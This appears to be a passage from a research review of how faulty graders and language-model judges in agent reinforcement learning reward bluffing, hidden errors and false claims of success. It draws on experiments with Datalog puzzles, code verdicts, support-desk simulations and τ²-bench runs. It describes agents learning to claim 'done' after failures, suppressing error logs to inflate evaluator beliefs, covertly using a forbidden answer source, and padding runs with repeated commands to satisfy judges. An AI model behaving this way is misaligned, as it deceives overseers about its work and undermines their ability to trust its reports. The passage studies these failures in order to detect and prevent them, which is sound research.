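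*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly training can amplify an existing fault. The starting model passed a flawed checker 69.5% of the time but was right only 30.5% of the time. After GRPO on 320 sampled answers, in groups of eight, it passed 99.4% of the time and was right 2.2% of the time. The pass rate rose and accuracy fell in all five repetitions.

But grading errors don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against test suites that accepted some broken programs. The share of these false passes fell in one set of runs and stayed flat in the other two. This matches what Rad and colleagues predict for graders that pass correct work more often than incorrect work, because correct programs then crowd out incorrect ones. That can't happen in a group where every run has failed, since the group contains no correct work.

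### A verdict that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov set up the choice between bluffing and honesty in three ways, one of which is the buggy-code task described earlier.

| Setting | Verdict that earns b unchecked | Verdict that earns r if it passes a check | Items on which the unchecked verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | "Derivable", with no valid proof | "Underivable", with a list of everything that does follow | Puzzles whose goal does follow |
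| Python functions | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input on which the function fails | Correct functions |
| School mathematics | "I don't know" | A numerical answer | None |

The logic puzzles use Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules. Each puzzle has 20 statements and asks whether one of them follows from the facts. A program can check a proof that it does, or a complete list showing that it doesn't. Bottman and Oblomkov still gave 0.6 points for answering "derivable" without a proof. They wanted every puzzle to have an exact answer but the scoring to imitate code, where tests can show that a function is broken but not that it is correct.

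All three settings are far simpler than the work of an agent. The smallest model had 1.5 billion parameters, training lasted 30 to 200 steps, and each run was a single short answer with no tools.

The earlier comparison of b with pr, where p is the chance that the model's evidence is valid, carries over to GRPO. Whatever the mix of answers in a group about a buggy function, the bluffs have the higher average advantage when b exceeds pr. To cover a whole batch of functions, some of them correct, Bottman and Oblomkov extend this comparison. A small training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions when

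p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here b and r are the two payoffs, and the other symbols are:

- p̃, the model's success rate at producing valid evidence, weighted towards functions on which it still gives both verdicts. If h is the chance that it says "buggy", the weight is h(1 − h), so a function that always gets the same verdict counts for nothing.
- κ, the pull from correct functions. Training the model to say "correct" about these can also make it say "correct" about buggy ones.

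The second term has its own formula,

κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b).

W_t is the sum of the weights h(1 − h) over the buggy functions, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones. The model loses c points for calling a correct function buggy. The parameter s measures how much an update on correct functions also moves the verdict on buggy ones. It is 0 if the model treats the two groups separately and 1 if their verdicts move together.

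For one coding model before reinforcement learning, W_o/W_t was 1.04, s was 0.89 and c equalled b, which makes κ about 0.92. For honesty to rise from the first step, the average reward for the honest verdict therefore had to be nearly twice that for the bluff. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, W_o shrinks and κ falls. The condition then reduces to a comparison between pr and b, with p measured on the partly trained model.

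### The race between bluffing and improving

Before this training, the main logic model gave the honest verdict on 99% of underivable puzzles, with p at 0.77. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained it with different payoffs. When pr was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 times b, honest verdicts disappeared by step 60 and didn't return. When pr was at least 1.07 times b, the model still gave honest verdicts 94–100% of the time after 100 steps.

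A more able model can stay honest under payoffs that make a weaker one bluff. On harder puzzles, with r at 1.39 times b, a model with p at 0.66 was between 20% and 47% honest at the end of three runs. After a phase that rewarded only valid evidence, the same model had p at 0.77, and it was between 78% and 82% honest at the end of three runs with the same payoffs.

Bottman and Oblomkov used a lottery to test whether the runs that stayed honest just below the threshold did so because their evidence improved. The lottery rewarded the honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. At the start, the lottery and the checker gave the same average reward, but better evidence could raise the reward only under the checker.

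When pr started at 0.95 times b, all four runs under the checker lost much of their honesty but recovered to 68–85% honesty after 160 steps. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. In the checked runs, the success rate on new puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought pr above b. A shift toward easier puzzles explained about 1 point of a 12-point rise in the success rate during training, and real improvement explained the rest.

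Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the evidence has to improve before bluffs crowd out the honest attempts. They also recorded a forecast before running the harder puzzles. They gave each of the three checked runs a 4–13% chance of ending honest, and none did. The lottery runs all collapsed, as predicted.

These thresholds are for GRPO without the usual division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, on the main logic task, including the division would move the threshold close to r = b, so a smaller reward would keep the model honest. They didn't train a model to test this prediction.

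### Spillover from the other cases

Above the simple threshold but below 1 + κ, honesty falls before it rises. On the logic puzzles the dip was mild. Honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%. On code the dip was severe. With pr at 1.25 times b, one model went from catching 66% of buggy functions to almost none by step 20. It was still at 1% at step 60, and a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the payoff had failed, but the model reached 39% by step 100.

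To test whether correct functions caused the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov removed them from training. After ten steps the model reported 92% of the bugs, compared with 26% when training included correct functions. But without them, nothing discouraged the new habit of reporting bugs, and by step 30 the model was calling every correct function buggy. This result comes from a single run, as do all the code results, but it fits the formula well.

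An agent could also learn to claim success even if its grader never reads the report. Suppose an agent completes a task in four of eight attempts, graded by an exact end-state check. The four successes end with "done" and get +0.5 each. The four failures get −0.5 each whether the agent admits them or lies about them, so neither report scores better after a failure. Across the group, though, "done" appears mainly in runs that score well, while admissions appear only in runs that score badly. A model that learns this rough association will say "done" more often after failures too.

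Bottman and Oblomkov's models first learned much the same rough association, with s between 0.89 and 1.03, but they gave their verdict before writing any evidence. An agent writes its report with the error message already in the conversation. This should help it distinguish the two cases, so the spillover may well be weaker.

Too much reward for honesty makes models less likely to call correct functions correct. With pr at twice b, both code models still called 78–79% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. With pr at three times b, they caught 93% and 87% of the bugs but called only 45% and 52% of the correct functions correct. The measured values of s had implied an upper limit of about 2.2 on the ratio of pr to b. These models needed a ratio of roughly 2.1 to avoid the early dip, so the workable range is very narrow.

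### Starting generous, then cutting the reward

The race suggests rewarding honest verdicts highly until the model is good at supporting them, then lowering the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov propose lowering it once the trained model's success rate, multiplied by the new reward, r, exceeds b.

The researchers trained the main logic model for 100 steps with pr at three times b, then cut r to a level that would have put pr/b at 0.95 for the original model. Training had by then raised the success rate p to 0.87, so the ratio for the trained model was 1.06. The model remained 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. After the cut, bluffs returned to about 8% of its answers on underivable puzzles, but honest verdicts replaced them again. In models trained with the lower payoff from the start, honesty fell as low as 6% before recovering.

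The benefit was larger on the harder puzzles. The model that first trained on a reward for valid evidence alone never dropped below 67% honest in its three runs, while the one that started under the lower payoff fell to between 4% and 15%. The schedule has been tested only these two times, both on logic puzzles, and it depends on a checker that can recognise good evidence. A refund agent can admit failure more easily, since it only has to say that the payment failed. Practice may make the agent better at issuing refunds, but it won't raise the reward for admitting that one failed.

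### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that has stopped giving honest verdicts might have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart. Bottman and Oblomkov tested for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They fitted the probe to the main logic model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

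In random pairs of one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had moved towards "derivable", so with its original cutoff the probe mislabelled 55–98% of them. The models' internal states had therefore shifted in the same direction as their answers, while keeping the two kinds of puzzle distinct.

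This is good evidence that the models could still distinguish the cases they were misreporting. It is weaker evidence about how they use that information, because a probe can find a distinction that a model doesn't use when it answers. On this task, at least, the collapse looks much more like a change in reporting than a loss of knowledge.

### When "I don't know" always pays

The roles reverse in the mathematics setting, where "I don't know" always earns a reward and an answer earns one only if it passes a check. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so adding λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to every reward doesn't affect training. The rewards then become 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns too much credit, the model stops trying to answer.

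The model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly, so the threshold penalty was 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, it said "I don't know" to 1–3% of new problems after 100 steps. At four times the threshold, it said "I don't know" to at least 99% of them, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At this higher penalty, answering would have earned more reward than abstaining only if accuracy had reached 90%. The two runs reached 80% and 77% before the models stopped answering, which left hardly any answers to reward.

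A penalty slightly above the threshold worked much better. At 1.25 times the threshold, answering had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" once accuracy passed 75%, which the model achieved within 40 steps. It still answered 94% of new problems. It said "I don't know" to 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and to only 1% of the others.

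## Grading the final message or the whole run

Training reinforces the claims that the grader accepts, and a grader can reject a false claim only if it sees evidence that contradicts it. Suppose an agent has to read twelve supplier contracts, record in a spreadsheet which ones renew automatically, and leave the contracts unchanged. It opens nine of them, fills in the rows for the other three by guessing from their file names, and reports that it has read all twelve. In other attempts, the agent might make different false claims, and each kind of evidence exposes only some of them.

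| What the grader sees | A false claim it can catch | A false claim it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final message only | "All twelve are listed below", when the message lists nine | "I read all twelve contracts" |
| Final message and spreadsheet | "Every contract has a row", when three rows are missing | "I read all twelve contracts", when the agent guessed three rows |
| Full trajectory | "I read all twelve contracts", when no tool call opened three of them | "The spreadsheet is saved", when the save tool reported success but wrote nothing |
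| End state | "I left the contracts unchanged", when the agent overwrote one | "I read all twelve contracts", because reading a file doesn't change it |

A grader that also has the contracts could check the three guessed rows, but it would catch only the wrong guesses.

An agent's final message can be badly misleading on its own. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a research agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims could be verified. A grader that accepted those messages without checking would have passed all eight.

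When a task is to change something, the end state is usually the best evidence of success. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, favours rewards based on the end state because agents trained with judges may learn to hold convincing conversations without making the right change. But an end-state check covers only the parts of the environment that somebody thought to inspect. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

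In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared graders with access to different evidence on 100 personal-assistant runs, for which people had marked 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. Their main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a grader finds most of the unmet criteria and raises few false alarms. A judge that read only the agent's response scored 0.65. Two graders that could inspect the end state but not the trajectory each scored 0.92, and the researchers' own SAURON, which searches both, scored 0.96. But these systems differ in more than their evidence, and another grader with access to both sources scored only 0.52. In a cleaner comparison, removing SAURON's access to the trajectory lowered its F1 by 0.15 on a test set that included deliberately injected faults.

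In some of those faults, as in the failed save in the contract task, the agent's action left the environment unchanged. A judge that read the response and the full trajectory, but not the end state, flagged runs with these faults 20 percentage points *less* often than matching runs without them. SAURON, which compares the trajectory with the end state, flagged every faulty run and none of the matching runs.

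### How a partial view rewards appearances

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when evaluators see only part of what happened. Evaluators compare pairs of runs, and the agent trains on a reward inferred from their choices. In the paper's model, evaluators form a belief about what happened from what they see, and they tend to choose the run that is worth more according to that belief. Training therefore favours whatever behaviour looks best to them on average.

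In one paper's main example, an agent is supposed to install two software packages, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 10 points and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Skipping the package is worth 0. If a log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator assigns a 10% probability to a hidden failure, so it values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

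| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 on average, but to the evaluator it appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7. Training therefore favours it over the better policy of showing errors. With these values, the incentive disappears once the evaluator thinks there is more than a one in three chance that such a log hides a failure.

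Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its runs more than a reference policy would, and so looks better overall. They also define *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimates but does worse by the evaluator's own standards. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail the user doesn't want, because the evaluator wouldn't otherwise believe a quiet installation had worked.

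Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best with one that looks best but isn't. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is truly best, so apparent value minus true value is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

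The theorem describes the policy that scores best, which real training may not find, and the experiments used simulated evaluators in tiny environments. The theorem also leaves out agents that tell the evaluator how the work went. Lang and colleagues mention an agent that assures its owner that investments are growing when they aren't, but they don't analyse this case. An agent has more freedom in a final message than in a log, since the agent can invent a success as well as hide a failure. The incentive to inflate is probably stronger in a final message, unless the evaluator discounts what the agent writes.

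One remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, using exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. This method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show a preference between hiding errors and leaving them visible.

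In later work, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises the belief model to try to learn what evaluators want even when their beliefs are faulty. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends the idea by examining when an assistant has an incentive to interfere with what a person sees. In its experiments, an assistant with no private information had no such incentive, and the incentive grew as the assistant had more private information. Interference could be helpful in that game because it could also pass on information.

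In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem for language-model agents and add training experiments. They gave small models access to a forbidden source of answers and rewarded them only for answering search questions correctly. The models came to use the forbidden source almost every time, and sometimes presented what they found there as the result of an ordinary search.

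### Judges at a simulated support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests how much language-model judges miss when they read only the reply. The test uses a simulated support desk much like the refund shop. A script handles each request correctly in six steps. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so every faulty run has a matching correct one.

The judges graded 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the agent's reply exactly as it was:

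- The agent looks up the order again instead of the refund policy.
- It looks up the policy for a product that doesn't exist.
- It issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible.
- It refunds the wrong amount.

The other two change the reply, because the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds an invented promise.

A 14-billion-parameter model graded the runs in two ways: once seeing only the request and the reply, and once seeing every step, with instructions to check each one. An 8-billion-parameter model also graded the runs step by step. The three setups flagged the following shares of runs as faulty.

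| Runs | Number | Reply only, 14B | Every step, 14B | Every step, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, outcome still right | 125 | 43% | 100% | 98% |
| Reply unchanged, wrong amount refunded | 75 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped early | 50 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50 | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| Clean | 100 | 33% | 0% | 100% |

When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge receives exactly the same text as for the clean twin, so it can't detect the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each such fault, because it also flags many clean replies, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean twins that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. For these faults, the difference is zero for the reply-only judge and 100 percentage points for the 14B step judge.

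The 8B judge caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run. Its verdicts would be nearly useless as rewards, because good and bad runs would almost always score the same. It named the correct faulty step in 222 of its 297 detections, so it wasn't responding at random. Mohammadi tested only one 8B model with one prompt, so the problem may come from either the model or the prompt.

The 14B step judge checked the procedure very well but the report poorly. It caught only 18% of the invented promises, the fault closest to an overclaim. In one run, the agent added that it had cancelled the customer's subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times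 it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

The grader's instructions mattered as well as the evidence it saw. When the 14B model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its margin on faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 100 points to 69.

Mohammadi also ran a small test with naturally occurring mistakes, using the same 14B model as the agent. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13, but also 18 of the other 47. The step judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the other 47. In all seven faulty runs that the step judge missed, despite seeing the whole trajectory, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as if the matter were settled. These runs closely resemble the false success in the refund example.

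### What a complete record can hide

Coding agents produce much longer runs. In Rahman and colleagues' data, runs average 28 steps on software tasks and 33 on terminal tasks, and some reach 200. Annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six leading models then tried to find it. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs. On bioinformatics runs, which average ten steps, the best result was 63.2%. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps of it in 48.7%.

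Failed runs can be hard to grade because they seldom end with an obvious error. Annotators had marked the last step as correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs. The contract review would be similarly hard to grade, because every tool call in it works and the judge has to notice that three other calls are missing.

Judging whether a run failed is easier than finding the mistake, but the models made different kinds of error. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures. Newer models may well do better. Size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their annotations located mistakes better than much larger general-purpose models.

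A trajectory also contains the agent's own commentary. Halfway through the contract review, the agent might write "I have now gone through the remaining files". A judge that accepts this sentence as proof is relying on the claim it is supposed to check, and confident wording may make this mistake more likely. SAURON guards against it by making one model cite the source of each claim about the run. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model gets only the claim and the cited passage, and checks whether the passage supports the claim. When Sanayei and colleagues removed all checking of claims, F1 fell by 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%.

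Agents can also add steps that look like careful work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a reward for completing each stage of a plan, and a judge decided some of the rewards. One possible requirement was that the agent had repeatedly tried a fix and tested it. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

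Wang and colleagues therefore added an automatic penalty for repeated and empty commands. A model trained without the penalty issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. It solved 49.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the penalty. The judge had access to the repeated commands but wrongly counted them as progress.

Some graders read a summary of the run rather than the run itself. Ding and colleagues point out that a logged summary can differ from what the agent did, so a reward based on it can credit work that never happened. If a summary of the contract review turns the agent's plan into "reviewed twelve contracts", the judge won't see that the agent never opened three of the files. Ding and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

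An exact record of the run fixes this problem, but a grader that compares the agent's answer with an old copy of a web page may still reward an answer that is no longer true.

### One score or a score for each step

Developers have to decide what evidence a grader sees and how many scores it gives. These choices are easy to confuse because discussions of step-by-step grading often involve both. Mohammadi's step judge reads the whole run but gives it one verdict. The penalty in *Lean4AgenticRL* instead scores individual commands using simple patterns, which doesn't require checking whether the task succeeded.

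The number of scores affects what training can correct. Suppose the agent read nine contracts carefully and then claimed to have read twelve. A single score rewards or penalizes the careful reading and the false claim together. Separate scores could lower the reward for the false claim alone, if the grader had evidence that it was false.

*Lean4AgenticRL* combines a score for the run's outcome with adjustments for each step. Each step starts at 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. In a successful run, a step gains 0.5 if it belongs to a completed stage and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. In a failed run, it gains or loses 0.2 instead. A step that triggers the penalty for repeated or empty commands gets at most −1, even in a successful run.

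Wang and colleagues apply the stage and command scores only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. If every attempt fails, steps in completed stages score −0.8 and other steps −1.2, so training still gets a signal. But the stage judge's mistakes matter most on tasks the agent can't yet do, because the outcome can't outweigh them.

Individual steps are harder to score correctly for agents than for mathematics. A grader can check a line of algebra as soon as the model writes it. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, explains that the value of a web search depends on what it returns. One alternative is to score each action only after its consequences are known.

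The evidence on which approach trains better agents is mixed. *LOGIGEN* cites earlier work in which rewarding the final state worked better than supervising the process. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues on software tasks, a model trained only on outcomes improved for 15 steps but fell back to near its starting level by step 20. A model trained with the combined scores improved throughout the 30 steps. These experiments measured how many tasks the agents solved, so they don't show which method produces more honest reports.

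### The cost of reading more

Final messages are short, so they are cheap to grade. In fault tests by Sanayei and colleagues, a judge cost 2 cents per run when it read only the response and 26 cents when it read the full trajectory. The trajectory also made the judge much better at telling faulty runs from clean ones. With only the response, it flagged clean runs 17 percentage points more often than faulty ones, but with the trajectory it flagged faulty runs 71 points more often than clean ones.

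The difference in cost adds up during training. Wang and colleagues trained their smaller model for 160 steps, with 32 attempts at each of 32 tasks per step, or about 164,000 runs in total. At the prices above, grading each run once would cost roughly $3,300 using only the response and $43,000 using the trajectory as well. Coding runs are often longer than the personal-assistant runs those prices are based on, so the difference could be larger.

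Sanayei and colleagues cite evidence that models are less accurate on longer inputs and when the relevant passage is near the middle. SAURON searches the trajectory for the parts relevant to each criterion rather than loading all of it. Giving it the full trajectory raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

Reading only parts of a run saves less when the grader must confirm that something never happened. On a benchmark where graders looked for 21 kinds of error, SAURON was more accurate than simpler judges but cost two to three times as much, partly because ruling out an error can require searching the whole run.

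A short program can catch some omissions without a judge. For example, it could compare the names of the twelve contracts with the files that the agent opened, using almost no compute. Mohammadi's rule-based checker takes a similar approach. It caught every instance of four of the six faults and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but it missed all 50 invented promises because none of its rules covered the text of the reply.

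## Why language-model judges believe confident claims

Even a judge that reads the whole trajectory can accept a false claim, as Mohammadi's step judge sometimes did. Judges seem to treat how an agent writes about its work as evidence of the work itself. Advani has unusually detailed data on this from 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench and 1,879 runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps.

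### Where false success is common

The τ²-bench runs come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and cover eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's checks marked 1,730 of the runs as failures. Advani then used a phrase search to sort these failures by closing message.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
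| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

About 22% of airline and retail runs failed, so roughly one run in ten in those domains ended in a false success. Only 15 telecom runs did. The simulated telecom customer can check whether the fix worked, and Advani suggests that this discourages false claims. That is plausible, but telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data. The phrase list also leans towards refunds, bookings and cancellations, so it may miss some false claims about phones. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would reach only 21%.

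False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, and Advani found that in these runs it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The AppWorld labels don't depend on phrases. An AppWorld agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately checks what the agent changed. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded no status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and the agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). Including successful runs, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about seven in ten of their success claims were false. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer models probably fail less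 often.

### Five judges and six prompts

Advani then gave about 300 τ²-bench runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Roughly a third of the runs were false successes, a third true successes and a third honest failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict. Advani combined the two into a single score for the judge's estimate of how likely the agent was to have failed.

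The measure of accuracy is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 tends to give the true success the higher failure score.

| What the judge received | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
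|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.478 | 0.576 |
| Full run without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| Full run and a checklist of five criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.479 | 0.605 |
| Full run, with instructions to review it turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Full run and the task specification (three judges) | 0.528 | 0.632 |

No combination reached 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best under every prompt, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better than the rest. Four of the five judges did better without the closing message, as one would expect if it had been misleading them. But with only about 100 runs of each kind, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

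The task specification listed the expected actions and the evaluation criteria, which the agent itself never saw. Adding it to an otherwise identical prompt raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama's stayed level. Advani concludes that the specification made no difference, because Sonnet scored as high as 0.640 without it, but that score came from a prompt that also left out the closing message. The specification seems to help a little, though a judge given the expected actions and the evaluation criteria ought to score far higher than 0.63.

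### Honest failures score worse than false successes

For training, the most important comparison is between false successes and honest failures. Both kinds of run failed, so a perfect judge would not favor either, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. Across all 25 combinations of the five judges and the first five prompts, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.30. At 0.18, a judge that sees one run of each kind rates the honest failure as the worse failure about 82% of the time. The pattern held after Advani removed explicit phrases of failure from the honest runs, with AUROCs from 0.14 to 0.32.

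A judge can score false claims of success above admitted failures without being biased against honesty. When an agent writes that it was unable to process the refund, the judge can confidently fail the run because the agent has reported the failure. If the agent instead claims that it processed the refund, the judge has to find the failure on its own. Whether or not the judge is biased, if these scores served as rewards, an agent that had failed would get a higher reward for claiming success than for admitting failure.

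For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama, the average failure score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs worded as honest failures than for runs worded as successes. The lenient grader in the worked example, which passes 20% of failed work, gives a false claim an advantage of only 0.2. But Advani's gap compares different runs, in which the agents also did different things. Advani also had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, which gives a cleaner estimate because nothing else changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of these 45 runs (24%), close to the 20% assumed in the worked example.

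### Closing language and the number of actions

Advani traces the judges' mistakes to two surface cues. On τ²-bench, the cue is confident closing language, and the rewritten messages are good evidence that it has an effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the prompt that removed the closing message and the one that removed everything the agent had written. Something in the tool calls must also have made the honest failures look worse. One candidate is the tool call that makes a transfer to a human, since a judge could recognise many honest failures from it without reading the agent's text.

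AppWorld agents write no closing message, so three of the judges saw only the sequence of calls the agent made to the apps. Advani argues that these judges took a long and complex sequence as a sign of completion, even when the calls only read data. For example, an agent asked to pay a friend might look through the transaction history repeatedly without sending money.

The evidence for this second cue is weaker. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls on average than agents that admitted failure (51 against 34), but on the easiest tasks they made fewer (23 against 37). Every run in the AppWorld test had failed, so a perfect judge would again have an AUROC of about 0.5. Advani nevertheless presents the judges' best AUROC there, 0.537, as a failure to detect false success. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 when it saw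 only the calls, and 0.274 when it also had the task and a reminder that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change.

### Changing only the words

Other researchers have isolated the effect of wording more strictly. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected one right and one wrong program for each of 200 contest problems in each of five languages. They then added the comment "correct code" at the top, which has no effect on what a program does. These are the shares of Python programs that four of the judges accepted:

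| Judge | Wrong programs | Wrong, with comment | Right programs | Right, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 64.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 49.0% | 83.3% |

The comment made every judge more likely to accept both right and wrong programs. For Claude and Llama, the pass rate rose more for right programs than for wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates, t − f, grew. According to Rad and colleagues' result, such a judge could still teach an agent to write working code. But Llama's false-positive rate more than doubled, which would also more than double the average reward for a false claim.

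Modest comments such as "I'm new to coding" had the opposite effect, lowering the share of correct Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 64.2% to 53.2%. An agent trained with that judge could lose reward for expressing doubt even when its work was correct.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes a similar experiment on web agents. The researchers rewrote the agent's running commentary in 800 runs, left the actions and screenshots unchanged, and had nine models judge the results. A more confident style by itself raised false-positive rates by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding made-up progress to the commentary raised them by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. In one run, the agent was booking a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge caught the mistake when it read the original commentary, but passed the run when the researchers added a claim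 that the site had confirmed the correct date.

A confident tone sways judges, but a specific false statement sways them more, and a false claim of success usually contains both. Judges that compare two pieces of code have a related weakness. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), labels such as "refined" and appeals to authority made judges more likely to prefer the answer that included them, even when the other answer was right.

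### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

People can be as easy to satisfy as language-model judges. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 τ²-bench conversations between agents and simulated customers, without telling them the outcome. The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, scoring them at least 5 out of 7. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those, or 57.5%, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. The raters' satisfaction therefore gave no indication of whether the agent had done the task, and neither did their ratings for clarity, respect and helpfulness.

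Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reproduced the human ratings closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. When these two models played a shopper who sees neither the tool calls nor the task, 59.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory had failed. A developer who validated a judge against customer satisfaction would find excellent agreement, even though the judge couldn't tell whether the refund had been issued.

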